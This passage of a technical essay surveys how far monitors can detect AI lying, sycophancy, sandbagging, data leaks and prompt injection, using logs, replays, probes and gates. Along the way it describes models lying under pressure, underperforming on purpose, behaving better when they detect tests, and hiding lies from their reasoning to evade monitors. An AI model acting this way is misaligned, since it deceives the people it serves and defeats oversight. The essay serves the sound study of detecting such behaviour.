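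"The agent asserts only what it believes" would also be a safety property, G(say(p) → believes(p)), if the log recorded beliefs, but none of the office's nine kinds of event records them. Sometimes the log contains a good substitute. If the agent reads "limit: 50" and then tells its manager that the file contains no limit, that one run is enough to show a violation, provided that the agent believes what it has just read. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "contextual falsehood" for a statement that contradicts something established earlier in the same conversation, and "introspective" for all other knowing falsehoods, such as a model's denial of a hidden goal that it has.

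### Same log, different beliefs

The case against deciding introspective honesty from a log is short:

1. Two agents produce the same log, in which each says p.
2. The first agent believes p, and the second believes that p is false. Only the second is lying.
3. A monitor that reads only the log must give both agents the same verdict.
4. "Satisfied" would be wrong for the second agent and "violated" for the first, so the monitor can only output "inconclusive".

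Hollinsworth and colleagues compared two models that both deny having a particular hidden goal. Only one of them is lying, but their transcripts have the same structure once the models' reasoning is removed.

Whether comparing more runs could help a monitor decide if a model is honest depends on what a belief is. If a belief is an internal state, two agents could have different beliefs even though they would respond identically to every possible input, so comparing runs would not help. But if having a belief just means acting in certain ways under certain conditions, agents with different beliefs would act differently under some condition, and comparing runs could reveal this. A single log would still not be enough, because agents that behave alike in one run may behave differently under other conditions. On this behavioural view, honesty is therefore a requirement on several runs.

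### Deception in a small war game

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses behavioural definitions that Ward and others had proposed. The setting is a structural causal game, which combines a diagram of what influences what with each player's choices and payoffs.

- An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently had it observed that it is false.
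- An agent intentionally causes an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. Had the outcome been guaranteed anyway, the agent would have been willing to choose the other policy.
- One agent deceives another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the proposition, and the first does not believe it.

In their example, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. The signaller knows its strength and either defends or retreats. A target sees this action but not the signaller's strength, and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 points if the target doesn't attack, and 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

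Suppose the target attacks only if the signaller retreats. The signaller's payoffs are then:

| Signaller | Defends, no attack | Retreats, attack |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 3 | 0 |
| Weak | 2 | 1 |

The signaller therefore always defends. The target can't do better than leave a defending signaller alone, since nine in ten are strong.

When the signaller is weak, this is deception about the proposition "the signaller is strong":

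1. The target believes the proposition. Had it observed strength, it would have held back, as it in fact does, and had it observed weakness, it would have attacked. The belief is false.
2. The signaller intentionally causes the target to hold back. If the target were certain not to attack, a weak signaller would retreat and get 3 points instead of 2. It defends only to prevent the attack.
3. The signaller does not believe that it is strong, because it would have defended whatever it observed.

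By the test used in the third step, the signaller doesn't believe that it is weak either, even though it has observed that it is. The definition still gives the right answer here because it requires only that the signaller not believe the falsehood. But "belief" here describes which facts an agent's actions depend on, which is not quite the usual meaning of the word.

The log of this game is "weak, defends, no attack". A weak signaller that simply preferred defending would produce the same log without deceiving anyone in this sense, because it would defend even if an attack were impossible. To tell this signaller from a deceptive one, someone has to fix the target's decision and see what the signaller does. Testing the target's belief also requires changing the game, so that the target can see the signaller's strength. Normal play never produces either situation, however many games a monitor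 watches.

Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that detects deception by checking every possible setting of a game. It makes no mistakes, but it needs the rules, the payoffs and both players' policies. They warn that the method may be impractical for larger problems. For a language model, the settings would include every conversation it might have.

### Asking for the belief separately

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, test a small number of such conditions on real models. They treat a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to lie, and compare this with what it says under pressure:

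1. A prompt gives the model a reason to misstate a fact, for instance in a press statement.
2. The researchers put neutral questions about the same fact to the model three times. For yes/no facts, they add two indirect questions.
3. Another language model converts each answer into a definite claim, or records that the model made none.
4. A program compares the claims. If the statement under pressure contradicts a consistent belief, it counts as a lie.

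For a yes/no fact, the evidence for a lie is six answers. If each answer comes from a separate run, the requirement is 6-safety. One of MASK's six scenario types needs fewer answers. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) explains that this type puts the relevant facts in the prompt, so there is no need to ask for the model's belief separately.

MASK does not test for dishonesty by omission, and it builds the intention to mislead into its scenarios rather than checking for it in each answer. Its honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so a model that evades every question under pressure would score 100%.

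Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. They list lie rates for ten, ranging from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power knew more facts but were, if anything, less honest. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic verdict on 86.4%. They later asked GPT-4o, without the pressure, whether its answers had been truthful, and its replies matched their verdicts 83.6% of the time. This gives the method some support, although those replies could also be untruthful.

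Newer scores are often much higher, though not always. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 95.4% honesty, according to the notes in *Honesty & Hallucinations*. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 88.3% for gpt-oss-120b but only about 45% for the model it evaluates, counting only cases where the model's knowledge was clear. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 has a lower honesty rate than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. It more readily followed system prompts that asked for conspiracy theories, such as a faked moon landing. In its written reasoning, it identified the claims as false but judged them to be "low-harm".

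Whether such an answer is a lie depends on whether role-play counts as lying. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* uses a corrected version of MASK that does not count obvious role-play as lying, and reports a dishonesty rate of 1.90%. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* gives a rate of 71.9% for an earlier xAI model, Grok Code Fast 1. Because the two figures come from different models, they don't show how much of the gap is due to the grading.

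MASK measures whether a model lies under pressure, not how well it can deceive. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared the MASK scores of 12 models with how often they won a game as a hidden impostor. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini scored high on honesty but won about as often as the average model, and the paper does not claim that one score predicts the other. A confident tone also doesn't show that a model believes its answer. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) reports an experiment in which a Qwen model's stated commitment to its false answers rose from 0.438 to 0.850 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its own estimate of how likely they were to be true stayed below 0.08.

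### Flattery and deliberate failure

Sycophancy is the tendency to abandon a correct answer in order to agree with the user. Suppose the user says, "I think invoice 17 is genuine, do you agree?" and the agent agrees. The agent may have reached that conclusion by itself. Detecting sycophancy requires knowing whether it would have answered differently if the user had expressed the opposite opinion, so the requirement is a form of noninterference, with the user's opinion in place of the secret. Two runs in which the user expresses opposite opinions can show a violation. But opinions can also contain evidence. If the user has just phoned the supplier, the agent should take the user's view into account. The office must therefore specify which influences it allows, as it did for declassification.

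Deliberate underperformance has the same structure. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained models to answer maths questions badly in English but normally in any other language. A wrong answer in English looks like a lack of ability, but asking the same question in French shows that the model can solve it.

An auditor who didn't know about the language condition might never try French. And the comparison shows only that the model performs worse in one condition, which can have an innocent cause, such as training data that covers a subject better in one language.

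### When the comparison run must seem unobserved

Checking that "the agent behaves the same whether or not someone is watching" also requires comparing two runs, but the run in which the agent believes it is unwatched is unusually hard to obtain. An auditor can give the agent the same task twice, once with signs of a test and once without. A difference in behavior beyond chance shows that the signs had an effect. But the agent may also behave the same because it suspected a test both times, so matching behavior is ambiguous.

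The comparison depends on whether the model believes it is unobserved, so the auditor needs to know this before making it. Removing the signs of a test may not be enough, because the model could be sure that a session is real and still expect someone to read the log.

This is a practical problem with current models. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model said it was being tested or refused to answer in about 13% of cases, and generally behaved unusually well after recognising a test. When Anthropic researchers suppressed the internal features that seemed to represent a scenario being artificial, the model mentioned tests much less and in some cases misbehaved more. It was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests explained only part of its good behaviour.

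Suppressing a model's suspicion that it is being tested approximates the missing run, but the result is a run of an altered model. If that model misbehaves, it may be because it no longer suspects a test or because the alteration damaged something else. What a model says about tests is also a poor measure of what it suspects, and different measures can disagree. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic found more spoken suspicion in that model than in recent ones, while data from Petri, an automated audit, suggested the opposite.

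The problem seems to be growing. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced such suspicions more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

### Adding reasoning and activations to the record

A monitor can also look for beliefs more directly if its record includes the model's written reasoning or its activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. The argument from identical logs then no longer applies, because two agents that say the same thing may differ in their reasoning or activations. In principle, the monitor can now check the rule G(say(p) → believes(p)) in one run. To do so, it needs a labeller that marks which reasoning or activations count as believing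 p, and someone must show that the labels track belief and measure how often they are wrong.

Cooney and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, explain that lie detectors are difficult to test because researchers need statements that they know to be lies. To get them, researchers must know what the model believes, which is itself a form of lie detection. They can therefore test a detector only on models whose lies someone can detect in at least one setting. A model that has learned to say that the sky is green may be lying, may believe it, or may be repeating a phrase by reflex. The team surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found little evidence that most of the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

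The researchers also trained 13 models of their own, which reason openly about a hidden behaviour but deny it in their answers. Some, for example, were trained to assume the user is a particular gender and to deny knowing it. To check that this assumption carried over beyond the training examples, the researchers gave these models new tasks where the user's gender matters, such as translating a sentence into French, where some word endings depend on the speaker's gender. Models built on one base model used the trained gender in 60% of cases, and those built on the other did so in 78%.

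The researchers then tried four detectors: a language model that read the reasoning, two probes (small classifiers trained on activations), and a detector that used the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" on unrelated questions. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing gives 0.50.

| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
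|---|---|---|
| Earlier probe (Apollo) | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| New probe (Did-You-Lie) | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The judge that read the reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models. But the researchers had kept only runs in which the reasoning revealed the belief, which favours any detector that reads it. A model that kept its lies out of its reasoning would be harder to catch. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what its reasoning contains. Anthropic treats this ability and the model's skill at covert side tasks as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

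Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results with more flexible probes and a much larger training set of about 163,000 conversations. Nearly all of the training data consists of falsehoods and matching honest statements that can be checked against the conversation or common knowledge, but the probes still transferred to introspective lies. On the pair of models that give the same denial, a probe caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

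They also tested seven of the models from the earlier study and one of their own. Their measure was AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. The probes' median was 90.8%, compared with medians of 62–75% for the three detectors in the table. Part of the difference may come from the test cases, because they kept only lies that a monitor reading the reasoning had flagged. The probes did no better overall than a simpler method, which asks the model whether it answered truthfully and compares the probabilities of the two replies. That method had a median of 91.3%.

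The probes did worst on the model that underperforms on maths in English, scoring 63%. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe, when asked, that it has the hidden goal. The score rose to 93% once the conversation contained an example of the behaviour. Their explanation is plausible, and they support it with a second method of reading activations. But if a detector's failures can always be explained by a missing belief, no test can show that the detector is wrong.

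Probes can also learn to detect something that usually accompanies truth instead of truth itself. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built three tests in which the two conflict. In one, a model must answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets, "(13)", and a wrong one in the required form, "[11]". A probe that detects obedience to instructions will score the wrong answer as more truthful. The other two tests make truth conflict with how likely the text is and with what a fictional character believes. All eight earlier probes failed at least one test. A new probe passed all three, so the fault may lie in the training data rather than in probes as such.

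Both groups also had to decide which beliefs count when a model takes on different personas. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers secretly towards one cloud provider and to behave normally with free users. When the model denied this to business customers, the probe caught 94% of the lies. When it gave the same denial to free users, the probe flagged only 2%. The researchers suggest that the model adopts a different persona with free users, one that "believes" it has no hidden goal. Von Klinski and colleagues instead measure lies against what the model says in its default role as a helpful assistant, even when it is playing a conspiracy theorist, because the user receives the same false information either way. An office has to choose one of these standards before it can say whether a probe that doesn't flag a statement is correct or has missed a lie.

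## How much can repeated runs and statistics recover?

A monitor that can't decide a requirement may still guess better than chance whether a run meets it. Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant for the delivery address on file, and the assistant answers "O+", a blood group. That is a good reason to suspect a leak from another customer's record, but it isn't proof, because someone may have typed the blood group into the wrong box. If the assistant had given another customer's address, the answer would have looked normal. Xu works out how well any monitor can guess from one run, and measures how much a second run adds.

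### The best possible guess from one run

Xu scores monitors by balanced accuracy, which here averages the shares of violating runs flagged and compliant runs passed, so flagging everything scores 50%.

The best achievable score depends on how much the traces of violating runs differ from those of compliant runs. Total variation distance measures this difference on a scale from 0 to 1, as the largest gap between the probabilities of the same set of outcomes under the two distributions. Suppose an agent that ignores the secret price limit offers 38, 40 or 42 with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, while an agent that leaks the limit makes the same offers with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. An offer of 42 is 30 percentage points more likely from the leaking agent, and no other set of offers has a larger gap, so the distance is 0.3. A monitor that flags every offer of 42 catches 50% of the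 leaking runs and passes 80% of the compliant ones, for a balanced accuracy of 65%.

No monitor can do better than that, as a short proof shows:

1. Let P₀ be the distribution of traces from compliant runs and P₁ the distribution from violating runs. Let A be the set of traces that the monitor passes.
2. The monitor passes a share P₀(A) of compliant runs and flags a share 1 − P₁(A) of violating ones. Its balanced accuracy is therefore ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)].
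3. By definition, the difference in brackets is at most the total variation distance. Balanced accuracy is therefore at most one half plus half the distance.
4. A monitor reaches this limit if it passes exactly those traces that are more likely under P₀ than under P₁. Random choices can't improve on it, because a monitor that makes them only averages the scores of monitors that don't.

The inequality is a classical result in statistics. Xu uses it to work out how much of a monitor's poor score was unavoidable with only one run and how much came from information the monitor failed to use.

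| Distance | Highest balanced accuracy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Leaked addresses look just like the customer's own |
| 0.5 | 75% | Half of the leaks show the wrong kind of value, such as a blood group, and the monitor flags only those |
| 1 | 100% | Every leak shows the wrong kind of value |

At distance 0, even a more capable monitor does no better than random guessing. A monitor that scores 75% may also be of little use in practice. It could reach that score by catching 75% of leaks and wrongly flagging 25% of harmless runs. If one run in 100 contains a leak, only about 3% of that monitor's alarms are real.

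For any single trace, some compliant system and some violating system could both have produced it, so one trace never proves a leak. This logical impossibility, described in earlier sections, holds at every distance, not only at distance 0. The distance is between two particular distributions of traces, and it may be large for the systems an office actually uses. The monitor can then guess well, although its guesses depend on an assumption about what leaks usually look like. The logical result also guarantees that some pair of systems has distance 0, so no monitor of single runs can beat chance against every possible leak.

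### Nine models and forty kinds of leak

Xu had to know the distance exactly to compare real monitors with the limit. The test covers 40 domains, each with one personal field that a customer might ask about. Each field has four possible values, chosen so that none looks more suspicious than the others.

To make the distance 0, a program draws two different values for the field and randomly assigns one to the customer and the other to someone else. In a clean run the assistant states the customer's value, and in a leak it states the other person's. Either way, the monitor sees a random value from the same four. To increase the distance, the program sometimes takes the leaked value from a different field. No value appears in two fields, so if this happens in 30% of leaks, the distance is exactly 0.3.

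Nine language models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether each session was safe to release. All nine are well behind current models. At distance 0 they scored about 50%, the best possible score. At distance 1 they averaged 60.9% and the best reached 70%, while a 20-line program that checks whether the value belongs to the requested field scored 100%.

The models could mostly recognise a wrong kind of value when told to look for it. When Xu added an instruction to check whether the value was of the right kind for the field, the average score at distance 1 rose from 58.9% to 83.8% across the seven models that took both tests. This closed 61% of the gap to a perfect score. At distance 0 the instruction made no real difference, as the theorem requires. Xu found no sign that more capable models came closer to the limit, but a sample of nine models could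 reveal only a strong relationship. The remaining 16-point gap at distance 1 is unexplained, and capability may account for some of it.

Even when the distance is large, a monitor also needs to know which traces indicate a leak. In a control test, leaks always showed one particular value out of the field's usual four. The distance was still 1, but the value looked normal, and only someone who knew how Xu had built the test could have used it. The models averaged 49.8%, and the 20-line program scored 50%. An office that wants its monitor to use this kind of pattern must first collect examples of leaks.

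### Running the request again

At distance 0, the monitor needs more information. It could look up the customer's true value, if the firm stores it. It could also use a replay, which runs the same request again with one chosen input changed, in this case the other customer's data. If the answer changes too, it depended on data the assistant should not have used.

Xu tested both sources, with and without an explicit rule for comparing the values. Xu also asked some models to imagine the second run instead of showing them one.

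| What the monitor had | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4%, imagining a second run |
| One run and a replay | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One run and the stored true value | 68.2% | 100% |

Both the extra information and the rule mattered. One model that was given the customer's true value still scored 49% without the rule. With the rule, all six models given the stored value were right every time. Models given the replay and the rule scored from 70% to 100%.

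The imagined run failed because the models had no way to know what it would contain. The value they imagined matched the real one 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four values. Usually they repeated the value they had already seen, concluded that nothing had changed and approved the session. When they imagined a different value, the rule required them to block the session, but they did so only 15% of the time. Xu also let the models answer "cannot verify", the only correct answer for a single run at distance 0, and they chose it in 12.6% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the clean sessions.

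Looking up the true value is the better method, but it only works for facts the firm has on record. Nobody has a record of what the office agent would have offered the supplier under a different price limit, so the office needs a replay to find out.

Xu repeated the test with a real software flaw. NVD's *CVE-2025-25183 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of vulnerabilities, describes a fault in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. To save time, vLLM stores its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuses it for prompts that begin the same way. An attacker could craft a prompt that vLLM confused with someone else's, a collision that made it reuse the wrong stored work. Version 0.7.2 fixed the fault. Xu created such a collision using the faulty code and varied whose data was in the affected slot. The monitors averaged 51.0% from one run, 63.5% with a replay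 and 92.6% with a replay and the rule. When the experiment instead compared the faulty code with the repaired code, the scores were one or two points lower.

Longer records didn't help. Xu placed the requested value in the middle of agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns, and the average score from one run stayed near 50%, within a 0.7-point range. With a replay and the rule, five of seven models did at least as well on long sessions as on short ones. The other two lost up to 39 points.

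### Does the method work for sycophancy?

Detecting sycophancy, like detecting a leak, takes two runs. Xu tested this with 40 claims and two simulated assistants, an honest one that always reported whether the claim was true and a sycophantic one that always agreed with the user. Xu kept only the runs in which the assistant agreed with the user, so the two assistants' runs looked identical and the distance between them was 0. When Xu replayed these runs with the user expressing the opposite opinion, the honest assistant contradicted the user, while the sycophantic one changed its answer.

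On sycophancy, the monitors again scored about 50% with one run, whether or not they imagined a second run. With a replay and the rule, they averaged 83.9%, but the scores ranged from 50% to 100%. GPT-4o mini scored in the high nineties on leaks but 50% on sycophancy. GPT-4o scored 99% without the rule and 89% with it. An office that has tested a monitor on leaks therefore can't assume the monitor will detect sycophancy, even when it has the right pair of runs.

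### When the same request gets different answers

A changed answer proves a leak only if nothing else could have changed it. Language models often give different answers to the same request, partly because they choose words at random. Operators can turn this off by setting the "temperature" to 0, which makes the model always choose its most likely next token, but the answers may still differ. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which a Qwen model answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

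The difference comes from rounding. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds numbers. Because computers round each sum, a different order can give a slightly different total, which is enough to change the model's choice between two almost equally likely words. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) warns that the effect can be large enough to invalidate benchmark results. Strictly speaking, the server violates noninterference, because other users affect the answer even though none of their data reaches it.

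Thinking Machines also wrote software that always adds numbers in the same order. With it, all 1,000 answers were identical, but in a speed test the server took 42 seconds instead of 26. An office that runs its own model could accept the slowdown to get exact replays, but one that rents a model from a provider usually doesn't have that choice.

When an agent answers randomly, replays can give strong evidence of a leak but often can't prove one. Suppose the office agent offers either 40 or 41, and both offers are possible whatever the price limit. Any series of offers could then come from an agent that ignores the limit, even if some series are very unlikely. Xu proves that no finite number of runs can establish a violation with certainty when the same answers are possible under both conditions. In that case, the requirement is not k-safety for any k. Two runs were enough in earlier sections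 because the agent always gave the same answer to the same inputs.

The number of replays an auditor needs for reasonable confidence depends on the size of the difference they want to detect. Suppose the auditor sends the same supplier email k times with a limit of 50 in the file and k times with a limit of 35, to detect a difference of ε in the probability that the agent offers 41.

1. The auditor calculates the share of offers of 41 under each limit, and reports a leak if the two shares differ by more than ε/2.
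2. This gives the right answer if each share is within ε/4 of the true probability.
3. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, the chance that a share is off by more than t is at most 2e^(−2kt²).
4. To keep the total chance of error below 5%, the auditor allows 2.5% for each share. With t = ε/4, this gives k = 8 ln(80)/ε², or about 35/ε².

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any probabilities, so it usually gives a larger number of runs than necessary. If the probabilities are near 50%, the normal approximation gives about 7.7/ε² runs.

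| Difference to detect | Replays per limit, guaranteed | Replays per limit, approximate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 880 | 190 |
| 10 points | 3,500 | 770 |
| 5 points | 14,000 | 3,100 |
| 1 point | 350,000 | 77,000 |

Halving the difference quadruples the number of replays needed to detect it. Xu proves that no method can avoid this growth, although a better method may reduce the constant factor. Detecting the 0.1-point difference in the scheduling assistant's choices would take nearly 8 million replays for each hidden reason.

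Larger effects take fewer runs to find. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for a timing leak at 17 companies that sell access to language models. Like vLLM, many of these services store their work on recent prompts, so a prompt that begins like a stored one gets a faster response. If customers share the store, a fast response suggests that someone else recently sent a similar prompt. Because a single fast response could be luck, the researchers timed 250 prompts that should have been in the store and 250 that should not, in random order, and tested whether the two sets of times differed.

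In September and October 2024, researchers detected stored prompts at eight companies, seven of which shared the store among all customers. Each test had at most a one in 100 million chance of a false alarm, and the most expensive test of a chat model cost $8.44. At least five companies made changes after the researchers told them. But the test found nothing at DeepSeek, although DeepSeek's usage figures confirmed that it was reusing stored prompts, so failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none.

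Gu and colleagues also had a problem repeating measurements. To find out whether a prompt is in the store, an attacker has to send it, which may put it there. If the attacker sends it again, a fast response may be due to their own earlier request. Replays of an agent can have a similar problem if the agent keeps information from the earlier run, so an auditor has to restore its memory and files each time.

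### Differences too small to matter

With enough replays, an auditor will also find differences that don't matter. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked an older Llama model whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, using one version of the question without dots after the initials and one with them. Over 168,700 answers to each version, the share of "yes" was 87.0% for one and 94.8% for the other. By a standard test, the two versions almost certainly differ in how often they get a "yes".

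An office could get the same result by changing "50" to "50.00" in its secret file. Its agent might offer 41 slightly more often, even though the price limit is the same. Acharyya and colleagues propose first testing several harmless rewordings and measuring how much the answers vary between them. The auditor then reports a difference only if the new share is further than some threshold from all of the harmless ones. This reduces false alarms, but a real leak may go unreported if its effect is no larger than the harmless variation. Using more rewordings without collecting more answers to each also makes the test less sensitive, because one of the estimates is more likely to fall near the new share by chance.

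### Which parts of an answer should the monitor compare?

In the replay calculation, the agent had only two possible offers. Its emails can differ in many other ways, and comparing whole texts takes far more runs. *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions* (Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2013) gives the number of samples needed to tell whether two unknown distributions are equal or differ by at least ε, where ε is twice the total variation distance. With n possible outcomes, that number grows in proportion to the larger of n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and n^(1/2)/ε². For a total variation distance of 0.1, going from two possible outcomes to a million multiplies the number of samples by a factor in the thousands, and even a short email has many more than a million possible versions.

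The auditor can avoid this by comparing only one part of each answer, such as the price. Xu tested this on the 40 domains, with an assistant that phrased its answer differently each time. Some monitors compared only the stated value, and others had to block the session if the answers differed at all.

| Balanced accuracy | Two runs | Four runs | Eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 87.5% | 99.2% | 100% |
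| Monitors that compared the stated value | 88.4% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| Monitors told to block any difference | 78.9% | 91.9% | 91.2% |

Two runs aren't quite enough here because each replay gives the other customer a random value from the same four. A quarter of the time, both runs have the same value and the leak is invisible. The measured scores are sometimes slightly above the best possible average by chance.

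The rule to block any difference should have scored 50%, since the wording of clean answers changed too. It scored higher only because six of the seven models didn't follow it and let harmless rewording through, which an office shouldn't rely on. The seventh, Qwen 2.5 72B, mostly followed the rule and scored about 55%.

Comparing only the stated value can miss a leak that is somewhere else. In another test, the assistant also mentioned a second detail in passing, and the leak was sometimes in that detail.

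| What the monitor compared | Leaks in the stated value caught | Leaks in the other detail caught | Clean sessions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the stated value | 99.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Everything | 100.0% | 90.4% | 75.7% |

Neither monitor is good enough to use if leaks can occur in both places. GPT-4o ignored some differences, so it blocked only 6% of clean sessions but caught just 40% of the leaks in the other detail.

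Xu also calculates how bad this trade-off can get. Suppose an answer has m parts, a leak is equally likely to be in any of them, and each part varies harmlessly between two runs with probability q. If the monitor compares s parts and blocks any difference, its balanced accuracy is ½[1 + (s/m)(1 − q)^s]. With 20 parts and a 10% chance of harmless variation in each, balanced accuracy is highest when the monitor compares nine or ten. With ten, it catches 83% of leaks but blocks 65% of clean sessions, a balanced accuracy of only 59%. If that chance falls to 1%, the monitor can compare all 20 parts and reach 91%.

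Reducing harmless variation therefore helps more than searching for the perfect set of parts. For example, "We can offer 40 a unit" and "Our offer is 40 per unit" are the same offer in different words. The formula assumes that the parts vary independently and that the monitor makes one comparison. With many replays under each condition, an auditor could measure the harmless variation and look for differences beyond it, but this would require the number of runs described above.

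Two defences against prompt injection already use replays on running agents, and both compare tool calls instead of wording. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reruns the agent with a neutral task in place of the user's, but keeps the material from websites and files. If the agent still makes a similar tool call, the call probably came from an instruction hidden in that material. Without the user's task to do, the agent may reach the hidden instruction earlier in the second run, so MELON stores that run's calls and checks later calls from the original run against them.

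*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the user's task and rewrites the outside material to make it less able to direct the agent. A tool call that disappears in the second run is suspect. At each step, the second run starts from the original run's history, because small differences in planning would otherwise build up and make the two runs impossible to compare. AttriGuard checks whether the calls have the same purpose, because requiring identical calls would have caused too many false alarms. None of the standard attacks succeeded against it, and it used about twice as many tokens as an unprotected agent. When attackers knew how the defence worked and could keep adjusting their text, 6.6% of attacks on an agent using Gemini 2.5 succeeded. AttriGuard doesn't cover attacks that only affect what the agent writes, so it wouldn't detect a price limit hidden in the wording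 of an email.

### A bias that two judges missed

In Xu's first version of the leak test, a monitor could beat chance by flagging large values, without understanding the question. Xu had written the pairs of values by hand, one belonging to the customer and one to a different customer. Two frontier language models had judged the two values indistinguishable in all 40 domains, but in 25 of the 28 pairs that could be ordered, the other customer's value was the larger, higher or later one. If the values were interchangeable, a result this lopsided would occur about three times in 100,000.

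Correcting the test overturned three findings. One model that had seemed impossible to help reached 79%. The correction also reversed an apparent finding that reasoning made monitors worse. The score for monitors that had the stored true value but no rule fell from 90% to 68.2%, because some had relied on the size of the value. Xu concludes that researchers should prove mechanically that a test gives no clues, as the coin toss in the corrected version does, rather than rely on judges to confirm it.

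### Can the system recognise a replay?

Xu's sessions were artificial, apart from the test with vLLM's code, and none used a real agent framework or memory system. The experiments covered leaks and sycophancy, so applying them to deliberate underperformance is still an analogy. Adding one sentence to the prompt closed most of the gap at distance 1, so other wordings could also change the scores considerably. An attacker who controls the other customer's data might be able to plant text that distracts the monitor from the comparison, but Xu did not test this.

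Xu also notes that a system may behave well only when it recognises a replay, as models may with tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) used 746 records of tests and real use, and asked 12 models directly which kind they were reading. The chance that a model rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 76% to 89%, where guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model outperformed the older ones.

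These figures measure how well models recognise tests when asked, not how often they consider the possibility unprompted or change their behaviour as a result. Most of the test records also came from published benchmarks, which are probably easier to recognise than a replay of a real supplier's email. An office can make its replays harder to spot by copying real requests exactly and changing only the secret price limit. But the agent may still recognise the test if it can check the changed price limit against another file or notices that it has already answered the same email.

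## What changes if the monitor may block actions or read the program?

A gate is a monitor that can refuse an action before it takes effect, as Fides and AttriGuard do with tool calls. The office could put one between its agent and the payment system. If the agent tries to pay invoice 18 without approval, the gate refuses, and no unapproved payment has been made. The office could also let a monitor read the scripts that the agent writes, which may reveal what would happen in unobserved runs.

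### Gates that can only stop the agent

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out what the simplest kind of gate can enforce. It checks each step that a program is about to take, and its only power is to end the run. Schneider proved that such a gate can enforce only safety properties:

1. The gate sees one run, so its decision can depend only on that run. This excludes noninterference, which compares runs.
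2. The gate can't see the future. If the events so far break the rule, it must end the run even if a later event would have repaired the damage, because the run might stop before that event.
3. If the gate rejects a run, it does so after finitely many events. Every violating run therefore has a finite prefix that the gate rejects together with all its continuations, which makes it a bad prefix.

In one of Schneider's examples, a customer pays a seller for a service. The gate can forbid the seller from doing anything else before providing the service. But it can't make the seller provide the service, because a seller that stops has taken no forbidden step.

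The gate can't enforce every safety property either. "The agent answers each supplier within a day" is a safety property, since a day without an answer is a bad prefix. But ending the run doesn't produce an answer, and the gate can't stop time from passing. Schneider makes this point about a rule that limits how many seconds a user may wait for a resource. If the limit is in execution steps instead, the gate can enforce it by ending the run before it reaches the limit.

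For stop requests, ending the run is what the office wants. No monitor can decide whether the agent eventually obeys every stop request, but a gate can ensure that it does by shutting the agent down k events after a request. Like the deadline rule, this is stricter than the original requirement. The gate needs its own clock in case the agent hangs, and the gate must control everything the agent runs on.

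### Holding actions back

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) gives gates more powers. A suppression automaton can drop individual actions, an insertion automaton can add actions, and an edit automaton can do both. Everything that leaves a gate must comply with the rule (soundness), and a run that already complies must keep its meaning (transparency). Without transparency, a gate that blocked everything would pass.

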